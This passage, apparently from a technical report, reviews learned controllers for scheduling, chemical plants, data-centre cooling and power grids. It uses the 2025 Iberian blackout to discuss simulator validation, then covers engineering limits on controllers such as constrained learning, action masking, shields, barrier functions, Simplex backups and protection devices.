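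Some plant owners can't use a conventional solver because the built-in program that routes items through their production line is the supplier's trade secret. The owners control only the order in which jobs enter. Wimmenauer, Mihalák and Winands (2022), in *Monte-Carlo Tree-Search for Leveraging Performance of Blackbox Job-Shop Scheduling Heuristics*, trained a small neural network to predict how long each job would wait, given the jobs just before it. The tree search then used those predictions as its simulator. A more complex network was slightly more accurate in testing (96.2 per cent compared with 94.2), but the team preferred the simple one because it ran 2.4 times as fast and the search needed many predictions.

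Large orders are also difficult for an ordinary tree search, which treats 700 identical jobs as 700 different moves and wastes most of its computation. The team's version groups similar jobs, chooses a group and then chooses within it. In a test with 2,000 jobs and a known optimum, ordinary tree search produced a makespan 18 per cent above the optimum, compared with 10 per cent for "shortest processing time first". The version with groups came within 3 per cent.

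Wimmenauer and colleagues also applied their method to an electroplating plant with 6,000 jobs and 110 machines, and they report that the method is now part of a production plant's controller. It is the only scheduling method described here with a reported use in a factory. Wimmenauer worked for Aucos, the company that supplied the plating line's built-in scheduler, so this is a vendor's own report.

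### Rush orders, breakdowns and constraint programming

All these schedules assume that the list of jobs is complete and every operation takes exactly as long as planned. Suppose a rush order in the workshop with the saw and the drill needs one hour on each machine. If it arrives at hour 1, just before the saw starts on job A, it can go first on both machines and be ready at hour 3. If it arrives half an hour later, the saw is busy until hour 5, and the rush order is ready at hour 7. The makespan is 8 hours in both cases, so judging a controller on makespan alone gives it no credit for finishing the rush order earlier.

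A breakdown has a similar effect, since it removes a machine that the rest of the plan depends on. Rinciog and colleagues note that such events can quickly make the output of planning software obsolete, and that people on the shop floor often fall back on simple rules, such as doing the job with the earliest due date first. A learned controller can respond within seconds and may do better than such a rule.

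Rînciog, who led the sheet-metal study, later tested that idea much more strictly. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Production Scheduling* (Rînciog, 2023) compared AlphaGo Zero with a wide range of rivals on 6,000 simulated problems in which new jobs kept arriving. In the first of two set-ups, several machines could do the same operation. The constraint-programming method considered a limited number of upcoming operations and re-solved the problem as the situation changed.

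| Method | Average makespan | Computing time per run (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint programming | 6,543 | 176 |
| Plain tree search | 7,159 | 1,228 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 7,253 | 49 |
| Shortest processing time first | 7,258 | Less than 1 |

AlphaGo Zero beat the simple rule by less than 0.1 per cent, and constraint programming beat AlphaGo Zero by about 10 per cent. Part of constraint programming's lead may come from the choice of machines, because the learned programs and the plain tree search left that choice to a fixed rule that Rînciog suspected was too weak. Even so, the result undermines a common argument for learned scheduling, that exact methods are too slow when conditions keep changing. The solver needed less than two seconds for each of the roughly 100 operations in a run.

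In the second set-up, each operation could run on only one machine, and the methods performed almost equally well. The best average makespan was 11,598, and even choosing jobs at random came within about 0.2 per cent of it. The simulated factory had so little work waiting that the order of jobs hardly mattered. Any scheduling software is therefore likely to bring little benefit to a plant whose machines rarely have a queue.

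The choice of statistic can also make a method look better than it is. In this set-up, AlphaGo Zero found the best schedule more often than the other learned program or any of the simple rules, in about 1,700 of the 6,000 problems, but several of those rules had a better average makespan.

Rînciog's thesis also describes what went wrong in training. Programs that received the raw state of the factory and chose operations directly never learned which moves were legal. They made about four legal moves before an illegal one, in runs that need about 70. He made more progress by letting the programs choose among ten priority rules, as Boveroux's team did with their tree search. He also checked how well eight possible rewards, several from published work, correlated with the makespan. Most had no useful correlation, and some were higher when the makespan was longer.

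This evidence suggests that constraint programming is still the best default when a solver can solve the whole problem, or can keep re-solving the next part of it within seconds. The case for tree search is stronger when there are many hundreds of jobs to schedule and hours available for planning, or when the owner can't describe the production line in a form a solver can use.

### Steering a chemical process

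A process plant's controller keeps temperatures, pressures and flows near their targets as the raw material and the weather change, rather than putting a list of jobs in order. Engineers usually do this with simple feedback controllers and use model predictive control for the harder parts. A learned controller therefore has to offer something those methods don't.

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of plant control systems, developed a reinforcement learning controller with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. In January and February 2022, the controller ran part of a Japanese chemical plant, now owned by ENEOS Materials, for 35 days. It adjusted the valves of a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators had done this by hand because the plant's automatic control could not keep both the product quality and the liquid level right while making full use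 of waste heat. The plant then kept the controller in service. In 2023 the companies reported that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control.

The 40 per cent figure comes from a comparison with manual valve control on one column, so it can't be used to predict results at a plant where model predictive control already works well. The controller's length of service is more persuasive, because in about a year it has run in both summer and winter conditions, while the 35-day trial took place only in winter.

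Yokogawa's next well-known project is at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. The plant uses a liquid called amine to remove hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw natural gas. The amine absorbs the two gases, steam heats it to drive them off, and pumps return it to the start. The gas fails its quality limits if too little amine circulates, but too much wastes steam and electricity. Operators tend to circulate extra amine to stay within the limits, so a controller that reacts quickly to changes in the gas can save energy by keeping a smaller margin.

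The two companies report that the plant uses 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power. They introduced the controllers in stages and did not change the interlocks, the separate devices that shut equipment down when it reaches a limit. The savings are plausible, but how strongly they support the new controllers depends on what the plant was processing in the periods compared. If it handled 10 per cent less gas after the change, for example, it would have needed less amine and steam under the old control too.

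### DeepMind's work on cooling

A large cooling system can reach the same temperature in many ways. Running a cooling tower's fans faster uses more electricity, but it sends cooler water to the chillers, which then use less. The best balance depends on the weather and on how much heat the building produces, and fixed rules only approximate it.

At first, DeepMind and Google trained neural networks on past sensor data from Google's data centres to predict how different settings would affect energy use, and operators decided whether to apply the recommendations. In 2016 DeepMind reported the 40 per cent cut in cooling energy that later featured in coverage of its talks with National Grid. In the same announcement, it reported a 15 per cent cut in the data centre's total overhead, which is all the energy that doesn't go to the computers. If a data centre uses 12 units of overhead for every 100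 units of computing, a 15 per cent cut saves 1.8 units. That lowers the whole electricity bill by less than 2 per cent, though this is still a lot of money for a company as large as Google.

In 2018 DeepMind announced that the program was controlling the cooling directly, with operators supervising. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of many combinations of settings and picked the one that was expected to use the least energy within safety limits. The data centre's own control system checked the settings before applying them. DeepMind reported savings of about 12 per cent at first and about 30 per cent after nine months, as the program gathered more data.

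The 40 and 30 per cent figures come from different tests, and DeepMind had deliberately confined the automatic version to a narrow range of settings, so the lower figure doesn't mean that automatic control worked worse than advice. The 30 per cent improvement is relative to the cooling systems' performance before the program took over. Other changes to the equipment or its load during those nine months could account for some of it.

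The 2022 trial took place in buildings that Google didn't run. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments at two sites with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building control systems. The new controller learned from the existing controller's records and then operated the cooling equipment itself. It used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

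Luo and colleagues wrote the paper largely to describe the difficulties, which makes it more useful to engineers. One difficulty was learning from old data, because a rule-based controller responds to similar conditions in much the same way each time, so its records contain little about how other settings would have performed. Another was staying within the equipment's limits and meeting the occupants' needs at every moment. Measuring the result was also hard, because a cool week can reduce energy use more than a controller does, and two buildings provide few comparable days.

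### Comparing the evidence from real plants

| Controller | Sites | Baseline | Reported saving | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokogawa, distillation | One column | Manual control | 40% of steam | Yokogawa and the plant owner |
| Yokogawa, Fadhili | One gas plant | Earlier operation | 10–15% of amine and steam, about 5% of power | Yokogawa and Aramco |
| DeepMind, automatic control | Several Google data centres | Performance before the program took over | About 30% of cooling energy | DeepMind and Google |
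| DeepMind, buildings | Two | Existing automatic control | About 9% and 13% of energy | DeepMind, Google and Trane |

In all four cases, the companies that built or used the controller also measured the savings, so these field results are self-reported. They are still better evidence of practical use than the scheduling studies, nearly all of which took place in simulation. The distillation controller has the longest reported service, about a year, followed by Google's, with nine months of data.

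The building trial has the most informative baseline, because the learned controller had to beat automatic control already running the same equipment. Its savings were much smaller than those measured against manual control. The plants are too different to prove that the baseline explains the gap, but factory scheduling shows the same pattern, with AlphaGo Zero comparing well with a due-date rule but poorly with constraint programming. A plant owner who hears of a 40 per cent saving should first ask how well the old controls were working.

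Collecting better evidence would not be expensive. An owner could alternate between the old and new controllers, as the Chinese city did with Traffic-R1, but do so for a whole year and have an outside auditor read the meters.

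## Checking the simulator against the real system

A simulator result is useful to a system's owner only to the extent that the simulator matches the real system. This matters for any controller that learns in simulation, and most for one that uses search.

### Why search finds the simulator's mistakes

Suppose a grid company has five plans for relieving a line, and each would really save £100,000. The simulator estimates the savings at £90,000, £96,000, £100,000, £103,000 and £111,000. These errors average zero, so a check of the average error across all five plans would not reveal a problem. But the search picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is £11,000 too high. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, because the option that looks best is usually one that the model has overrated.

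The more plans a search compares in the same simulator, the more the simulator tends to overestimate the best-looking one. If the simulator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £10,000, the best-looking of ten equally good plans appears about £15,000 too good on average. The overestimate rises to about £25,000 with 100 plans and £32,000 with 1,000.

When all the plans are equally good, the error only means that the chosen plan does worse than predicted, but it leads to bad choices when some plans are harder to model than others. Suppose one ordinary plan saves £100,000 and the simulator predicts this exactly, while nine unusual plans save £95,000 each and the simulator's errors on them have a standard deviation of £15,000. The search will choose one of the worse plans about 98 per cent of the time. On a grid, the unusual plans are likely to be layouts that operators have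 never used, so nobody has checked the model against reality for them.

Running more simulations of each plan averages out chance events such as changes in demand, but not the model's own errors, because every run repeats them.

A controller trained with a model-free method such as PPO can also exploit its simulator if the same error recurs in training. But it doesn't search before each action, so a new error has fewer chances to affect its decision. Anyone checking a simulator for use with search should therefore measure its error on the actions the controller chooses, because the average error over all actions can be low even when the error on those actions is large.

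### Where the errors come from

| Error | Power grid | Road junction | Process plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics left out | The simplified load flow has no voltage | Queuing cars never block the junction | Foam never forms in the amine column |
| Wrong parameters | A power station gives less voltage support than the model assumes | Cars set off more slowly in the rain | A valve passes less than its rated flow |
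| Wrong forecasts | Wind output is 10 per cent too low | A football match ends late | The raw gas contains more hydrogen sulphide |
| People who react to the controller | Power stations schedule extra output because they expect payment for cutting it | Drivers move to the road with the longer green | Operators add a safety margin to its settings |
| Slow drift in equipment | Switches become less reliable with age | Dirt builds up on a camera | Deposits build up in a heat exchanger |

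All of these can cause distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a controller is trained in and those it is used in. It can also happen with a perfect simulator if the training runs never covered some condition, as in the study of signal control under changed demand. The remedy in that case is more varied training, whereas an inaccurate simulator needs correcting.

The errors also differ in how soon anyone notices them. A wrong forecast shows up within hours, and a controller that measures and replans every few minutes can often recover from it. Physics missing from the simulator may cause no trouble for years, until the grid or plant enters a state where it matters.

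### The Iberian blackout as a test of coverage

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power, according to POWER magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, set up an expert panel to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) explains that the panel's 49 members came from grid companies and regulators, and that experts from two unaffected grid companies chaired it. The panel's press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), calls the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first ever caused by overvoltage.

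Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth to maintain electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work. Voltage rises where there is too much reactive power and falls when equipment absorbs it. A lightly loaded transmission line produces more reactive power than it absorbs, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power.

In the half hour before the collapse, voltage and power flows oscillated twice. Operators damped the oscillations with steps that included reconnecting lines and reducing exports, both of which raised the voltage. From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so a plant that absorbed 60 megavars (the unit of reactive power) at 300 MW would absorb only 40 at 200 MW. Voltage rose further, and at 12:32:57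 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW. Each disconnection removed more absorption and raised the voltage for the remaining generators. The last link to France disconnected 27 seconds after the transformer.

The panel found several interacting causes. Some conventional power stations gave too little voltage support, and generators could disconnect at voltages barely above the permitted maximum. Operators also had to manually switch shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 they had about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity in use and no time to switch on the rest.

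ENTSO-E lists no AI controller among the causes of the blackout. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid company, suspects that a malfunction in a solar plant's internal controls drove the first oscillation. This is the closest case to a faulty AI controller, but the company's own report, *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), doesn't describe those controls as AI.

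A controller trained to relieve line overloads would probably have missed the danger on 28 April. Grid2Op handles voltage itself, so a controller trained in it has no need to learn voltage control. Low line loads were also part of the problem that day, but enliteAI's controller acts to relieve the grid only when a line is close to its limit. Its reward rises from 0.74 to 0.90 when the highest line load falls from 80 to 60 per cent, so the reward could have increased as the grid approached collapse.

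Judging by how these controllers work, one could even have made matters worse, though confirming this would take a test on a model of the Spanish grid. Some grid companies switch lines off to lower the voltage, but enliteAI's formula reduces the reward by 39 per cent for each line the controller takes out of service. Most competition entries since spring 2020 also follow a rule that reconnects any disconnected line, and reconnecting lines raised the voltage in Spain.

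Adding voltage to the simulator would help, but to reproduce the disconnection of the transformer near Granada, it would also need to include the lower-voltage equipment and its actual protection settings, some of which were stricter than the rules allowed. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that when the transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400-kilovolt (kV) side was 417.9 kV, well below Spain's limit of 435 kV. The voltage was most likely too high on the 220-kV side, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review by EPRI, an American research institute.

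It would also need a much shorter time step. The cascade lasted 27 seconds from the first large disconnection, less than a tenth of Grid2Op's five-minute step. A controller that acts every five minutes could have helped only by setting aside more capacity beforehand to absorb reactive power. The panel's simulations suggest that this could have prevented the cascade, according to POWER magazine.

### Replaying past days

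The first check is to replay past days in the simulator, choosing days that were not used to tune it. An engineer feeds in the recorded weather, demand and operator actions, then compares the predicted flows, queues or temperatures with the measured ones. Replay can reveal wrong parameters, as well as missing physics that mattered on those days.

A voltage surge six days before the blackout offered a good test for a simulator. EPRI reports that on the evening of 22 April, voltage in south-west Spain rose by around 20 kV in less than two minutes. A simulator that showed steady voltage for those two minutes would have failed the check.

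Replay can't show what would have happened if the controller had acted differently from the operator, because the records contain only the operator's actions. Replay also needs good records, which the panel lacked. Some generator owners had no fault records, and local distribution companies had no production data for units below 1 MW, mostly rooftop solar panels, according to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026). As a result, the panel could not explain some of the disconnections.

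The choice of test days matters too. According to a passage from the final report, reposted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Spanish voltage exceeded 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds, but the European rules for classifying incidents count an overvoltage only after 30 seconds. An engineer who chose test days from a list of official violations could therefore miss the short spikes that disconnect generators.

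### Comparing with a more exact model

The next check uses a model that is too slow for training or search. The engineer runs the controller's chosen actions through both this model and the fast one, and looks for cases where the fast one predicted better results. GridOptions does this every time by running a full load flow on its final plans.

This exposes errors caused by simplification, but even a full load flow normally describes the grid after it has settled following a change. EPRI notes that transformers with automatic voltage adjustment typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before their first correction, while some voltages in Spain changed by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds. Only a dynamic simulation, which follows the grid from moment to moment, would show what happens during that wait.

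Both models may also share a wrong assumption. Red Eléctrica (2025) says its daily calculations always assume that power stations meet their voltage-control duties, and that on 28 April some did not. Red Eléctrica is a party to the dispute over blame, but the panel also found that some stations fell short of the requirements. The panel did not determine whether those stations had exemptions. If ten stations should absorb 100 megavars each but absorb only 70, both models will overstate the total by 300 megavars.

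### Randomised training

Some errors will remain in the simulator, and randomised training makes the controller less sensitive to them. At the start of each training run, the simulator draws its uncertain parameters from a range. For example, a valve might pass anywhere from 90 to 110 per cent of its rated flow. The controller then has to learn a policy that works across the range. The results also show which parameters need to be measured more accurately. If performance drops sharply when a valve's flow is 5 per cent off, the plant owner should measure the flow through that valve.

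A search can use the same idea during operation by testing each plan in several versions of the model. If four versions have independent errors, averaging their results halves the standard deviation of the error. In the earlier example with ten equal plans, this reduces the overestimate from about £15,000 to £8,000 but takes four times as much computing. Averaging doesn't reduce any error that all four versions share.

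Randomising a simulator's parameters can't make up for physics it leaves out. A simulator that doesn't model voltage will never produce an overvoltage, however widely the engineer varies the line limits. The range for each parameter also has to include the true value, but a very wide range tends to produce a cautious controller that gives up some of the savings.

In the wind-forecast test by Fuxjäger and colleagues, a few harmful topology plans appeared even when the forecast was right, and altering the wind made them much more common. The team altered the wind only after training, so the test doesn't show how much randomising it during training would have helped.

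### Running in parallel without acting

The controller can then run alongside the existing system in what engineers often call shadow mode, receiving live data and recording what it would do while the operator stays in charge. This reveals faults that a simulator doesn't show, such as late or missing sensor readings, proposed actions that aren't allowed, and answers that arrive after the situation has changed. On the morning of the blackout, Spanish operators carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. EPRI points out that control-room analysis tools typically run every 5 or 10 minutes or on request, so rapid switching can outpace them. A controller's search would have the same problem if it started from five-minute-old grid data.

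A parallel run can't show the effects of the controller's actions, because nobody carries them out. In traffic, for example, it can't show how drivers would change their routes in response to the controller's signal timings. The run is also too short to include many rare events. If a dangerous condition arises once every two years on average, a three-month run has only about a 12 per cent chance of including one.

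Measuring how much performance is lost between the simulator and the real system requires a limited live trial. Before each action, the owner should record the simulator's prediction. If the predicted savings are 10 per cent and the metered savings are 6 per cent, the controller has delivered 40 per cent less than predicted. A later section covers the steps from advice to automatic control.

The grid and traffic-signal studies described earlier don't provide such a figure. Traffic-R1 has both simulated and field results, but they come from different cities and use different measures and baselines. Until a vendor shows predictions alongside measured results, a buyer should assume that a simulated saving is more likely too high than too low.

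### Alarms for unfamiliar conditions

These checks all take place before the controller takes over, but conditions keep changing afterward. An alarm can compare each new state with the training data and alert the operator when the two differ too much. It should check combinations of readings as well as single ones, because high solar output and low demand may each appear in the training data but never together. A second kind of alarm compares the simulator's last prediction with what happened, which helps catch slow drift.

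The threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. With a reading every five minutes, an alarm set to the most unusual 1 per cent of normal readings gives about three false alarms a day. At 0.1 per cent it gives about two a week, but it may miss a real problem.

An alarm also can't detect a problem that doesn't show up in the data it monitors. According to ENTSO-E, wind and solar output on 28 April followed the usual pattern for a spring day in Spain, so an alarm that monitored only generation might well not have gone off.

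Even with voltage data, experts disagree about whether there was a warning. Red Eléctrica says that nothing at noon could have predicted what followed, and regards the morning's voltage changes as normal. EPRI considers the large swings between 10:30 and 11:15 a precursor to instability. Between 11:04 and 11:09, voltage at some substations rose by about 30 kV but stayed within its limits, so an alarm based on those limits would not have sounded. An alarm based on the speed of the change probably would have, but it would probably also have sounded on 22 and 24 April, when the grid did not collapse. Operators might then have begun to ignore it.

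## Enforcing hard limits on what the controller may do

Even good testing and alarms will not catch every dangerous action, so a controller also needs something that keeps it within limits while it runs. Engineers can do this in several ways, which differ greatly in what they guarantee.

### Why a penalty is not a limit

A penalty in the reward discourages the controller from breaking a limit but does not prevent it. Suppose an overload deducts 100 points from the controller's score and a risky action adds 5. The action raises the average score whenever the chance of an overload is below 5 per cent, so a well-trained controller will take it. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points only lowers that threshold to 0.5 per cent. The controller also has to learn the chance of an overload from experience, and its estimate is least reliable in rare conditions.

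*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a test on the cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. With no penalty for breaking its limits, the controller broke them in 23.0 per cent of steps. With a penalty, it broke them in 21.8 per cent, and its average score fell from 88.5 to 54.4. The test shows that a penalty can fail, but three training runs with widely varying scores are too few to estimate how often this happens.

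### Constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning separates the limit from the reward. The controller solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is a cost (for example, 1 if a line is overloaded and 0 if not), γ is the discount and d is the total cost the owner will accept. The usual method turns this into a single objective,

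L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

where J_R and J_C are the expected totals of reward and cost. The multiplier λ is the self-adjusting penalty mentioned earlier. Suppose λ is 2, the limit is 5 overloaded steps a day and the controller averages 9. With an adjustment rate of 0.1, λ rises to 2 + 0.1 × (9 − 5) = 2.4. If the average then drops to 3, λ falls to 2.2.

The method's main weakness is that it limits only the average cost, as the E in the constraint indicates. If we ignore the discount, a controller allowed to overload a line for one step a day on average can run for 99 days without an overload and then overload the line for 100 five-minute steps, more than eight hours, on the next day. Setting d to zero rules this out in theory, because costs are never negative. But training only approximates the solution, and only for the conditions it covers. The multiplier is also used only during training,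 so nothing checks the controller's actions once it is in service.

In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a simulated grid with 118 connection points, where the controller decides which of 54 generators to run and at what output. They trained one controller with ordinary PPO and another with PPO and multipliers, then measured how often each overloaded lines.

| Conditions | PPO | PPO with multipliers |
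|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 6% |
| Line limits cut to 85 per cent | 49% | 16% |
| Demand raised by 15 per cent | 41% | 9% |

The multipliers also eliminated shortfalls in reserve capacity, which occurred 7 per cent of the time with ordinary PPO, but they raised the daily operating cost from £1.58 million to £3.50 million. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because ordinary PPO saved money by breaking the limits. A simple rule that starts the cheapest generators first and ignores line limits cost £2.89 million, and keeping every generator on cost £4.34 million. An overload rate of 6 per cent is a big improvement, but no grid company could treat it as complying with a limit.

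Constrained training can also make controllers perform worse. When Marchesini and colleagues tried it on a 14-substation grid, the constrained controllers struggled to run the grid and had more severe overloads than the unconstrained ones. The researchers suspect that the constraints made the task too hard to learn. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports a better result for a different safe-learning method, which switches grid connections. Voltage violations were below 0.5 per cent in every month, compared with 1.5 to 4.3 per cent when the controller did nothing. However, doing nothing is an easy baseline to beat, and some violations remained.

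Satheesh and Powell's *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) limits how long a traffic light may stay green and how many times in a row the controller may skip a light or a phase. They tested their method on simulated networks of 12 to 48 junctions in Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. It had the fewest violations in almost every test, but did not eliminate them. With all three limits in force, it moved about 2 per cent fewer vehicles than the best rival method, which broke the limits more often. The limits are meant to ensure fairness, so a violation means a long wait rather than a collision. A city can enforce a firm maximum green time more simply by removing the controller's option to extend the green beyond it.

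### Removing illegal actions

Action masking removes illegal actions before the controller chooses, as AlphaZero does with illegal chess moves. A policy network gives each action a score and converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose three traffic-signal phases have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the first phase is illegal at that moment, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number. That phase's probability becomes effectively zero, and the other two rise to 73 and 27 per cent.

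Kwesiga and colleagues use this method to enforce minimum greens, clearance times and the rule against mixing main-road and cross-street phases. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* masks every action except keeping the current phase during a minimum green or a yellow light. In a tree search, masking also saves computing time because the program never simulates the removed branches.

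Unlike a penalty, a correct mask allows no exceptions. But it only works for rules that a program can check from the current state, such as "a light must stay green for at least seven seconds". It can't by itself enforce a rule about consequences, such as "no line may overload".

The mask should also be in place during training. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) trained signal controllers in a simulator that allowed any phase change, then moved them to a second simulator with American signal rules. Some versions of these rules prohibited about 43 per cent of the changes. When a controller requested a prohibited change, the signal stayed as it was. That keeps the junction safe, but traffic on the other road may wait much longer than if the change had been made.

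Al Rafi and colleagues found that delayed commands reduced performance more than any other mismatch they tested. Real signals often count down before changing, and the tests used delays of 20 to 60 seconds. Delays also matter for safety checks, because an action that is safe when checked may no longer be safe when it takes effect.

### Shields

A shield checks each proposed action against stated limits and blocks or replaces any action that breaks them. It uses a model to predict what the action will do, whereas a simple mask does not.

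Suppose a line carries 92 MW and has a limit of 100 MW. Each extra megawatt from a nearby generator adds 0.4 MW to the line. The controller proposes to raise the generator's output by 30 MW. The shield then makes these calculations:

1. The increase would add 30 × 0.4 = 12 MW, for a total of 104 MW, so the shield rejects it.
2. The line has 8 MW to spare, and 8 / 0.4 = 20, so the largest increase within the limit is 20 MW.
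3. If the grid company wants a 5 MW margin for error, the line has only 3 MW to spare, and the shield allows 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 MW.

The margin cuts the permitted increase by more than half, from 20 MW to 7.5 MW. But if the meter reads 4 MW too low and the line actually carries 96 MW, the 20 MW increase would load it to 104 MW and the 7.5 MW increase to 99 MW. To respect N-1 security as well, the shield would have to repeat the calculation for the loss of every other component.

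*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning and described two places to put one. A shield placed before the controller gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, which makes it a more sophisticated mask. A shield placed after the controller corrects its choice only if that choice is unsafe. In the example, the first kind would offer increases of up to 20 MW, and the second would reduce a 30 MW increase to 20 MW. Both kinds should forbid an action only if it could endanger the system.

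The shield's designers write the safety rule in a formal language, which can express requirements such as "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds". They also supply a simplified model that includes everything the real system might do. A program then treats safety as a game between the controller and its surroundings, and finds the states from which the controller can stay safe whatever happens. The shield permits only actions that keep the system in those states, so it can prevent violations that are still several steps away. For example, it would make a car heading for a cliff brake while it still has room to stop.

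This calculation happens once, in advance, but it gets harder as the model grows. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates it and lets the designer set a threshold for acceptable risk instead of requiring certainty. The paper demonstrates this on small grid-world games in which a character has to avoid lava or a pursuer. A power grid with 118 substations has far too many layouts for an exact calculation, so shields for power grids usually check only a short way ahead.

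Separate shields can also fail to protect a shared limit. Suppose two generators, each with its own controller and shield, affect the same line equally. The line has 8 MW of spare capacity, so each shield allows its generator to increase output by 20 MW, which adds 8 MW to the line. Together the two increases add 16 MW, and the line carries 108 MW, which is 8 MW over its limit. The grid company needs either one shield that checks both actions together or a fixed share of the spare capacity for each generator.

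### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how fast a system may approach its limit. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a safety measure h(x) that is positive when state x is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The system's state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control action. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state,

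sup over u of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u] ≥ −α(h(x))

The expression in brackets is the rate at which h changes under action u, and "sup" means the highest value any available action can achieve. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. So the inequality requires that some available action keeps h from falling faster than α allows. If the controller always picks such an action, the system never leaves the safe set.

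For the line in the last example, h is 100 minus the flow in megawatts. Suppose α(h) is 0.5 × h per minute. At 92 MW, h is 8 and the flow may rise by at most 4 MW a minute, so the generator may increase by up to 10 MW a minute. At 98 MW, h is 2 and the generator may increase by only 2.5 MW a minute. The closer the flow is to the limit, the more slowly it may rise. If an unexpected event pushes the flow to 102 MW, h is −2 and the inequality requires the flow to fall by at least 1 MW a minute, back towards the limit.

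A program that enforces this rule changes the controller's command as little as possible. When the line carries 92 MW, the program leaves a command of 6 MW a minute unchanged and reduces a command of 15 to 10. In the cart-pole test, *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* reports no violations with such a filter and a score of 88.6, compared with 88.5 without it. The filter did not lower the score there, but a cart-pole is far simpler than a grid or a process plant. Across the test systems, the filter's success depended mainly on how well its model predicted the system's behavior.

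The method suits valves and generators, which change smoothly. Switching a substation makes the flow jump, so the method can't slow its approach to the limit. The guarantee also assumes that the controller acts continuously. If it acts only every five minutes, a permitted rise of 4 MW a minute could take the line from 92 to 112 MW before the next check.

### A backup controller with a switch

The Simplex design pairs a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust with a simple, trusted backup. A monitor decides which of them is in charge, and the backup takes over when the main controller is about to leave its safe range. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used this design to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system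 whose backup rolls the plane and pulls up to avoid hitting the ground.

With this design, engineers only have to verify the backup and the switch, which can both be simple. The backup could be the old fixed signal plan at a junction, or the existing feedback controllers in a process plant.

The monitor must switch to the backup controller while the backup can still prevent a violation. Suppose a line has a limit of 100 MW, its flow can rise by at most 2 MW a minute, and the backup needs two minutes to stop the rise. If the monitor checks the line every minute, the flow could rise for one minute before the next check and two more while the backup responds, adding 6 MW in total. The monitor must therefore switch whenever the flow is above 94 MW. If it checks every five minutes, the threshold drops to 86 MW, and the main controller can use less of the line's capacity.

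*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently after it takes over. Their version can return control to the main controller and retrain it to avoid the same mistake. Returning control should require a stricter condition than the takeover, such as ten minutes below 80 MW. Otherwise, control may pass back and forth every few minutes.

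*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) applies this version to a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with several energy sources. The backup took over only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable, and the system kept its safety properties even when an attacker tampered with the main controller's inputs. This guarantee, like a shield's, depends on the model behind the switching rule.

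### The protection already in place

Grids, plants and junctions already have protective devices that work independently of any controller.

A protection relay measures the current and voltage on a piece of grid equipment and opens a circuit breaker if they show a fault or a dangerous overload. It works regardless of why the controller took an action. But a relay protects the equipment rather than the power supply, and disconnecting one line can overload others, as explained earlier. Grid2Op automatically disconnects overloaded lines, but this only roughly represents relay protection, and Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully reflect how grid companies handle overheating.

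A plant interlock stops equipment, or prevents it from starting, when conditions are dangerous. For example, an interlock may cut the fuel to a heater when liquid stops flowing through the heater. In a well-designed plant, the most important interlocks have their own sensors and logic, so a fault in the main control system can't disable them.

A signal conflict monitor is the separate hardware that blocks conflicting greens at a junction. It measures the voltage reaching the lamps and checks the lit greens against a stored table of which greens may appear together. If two conflicting greens are on for more than a fraction of a second, the monitor takes over and makes the signals flash, usually until a technician resets it. Drivers then have to treat the junction as if its signals were not working.

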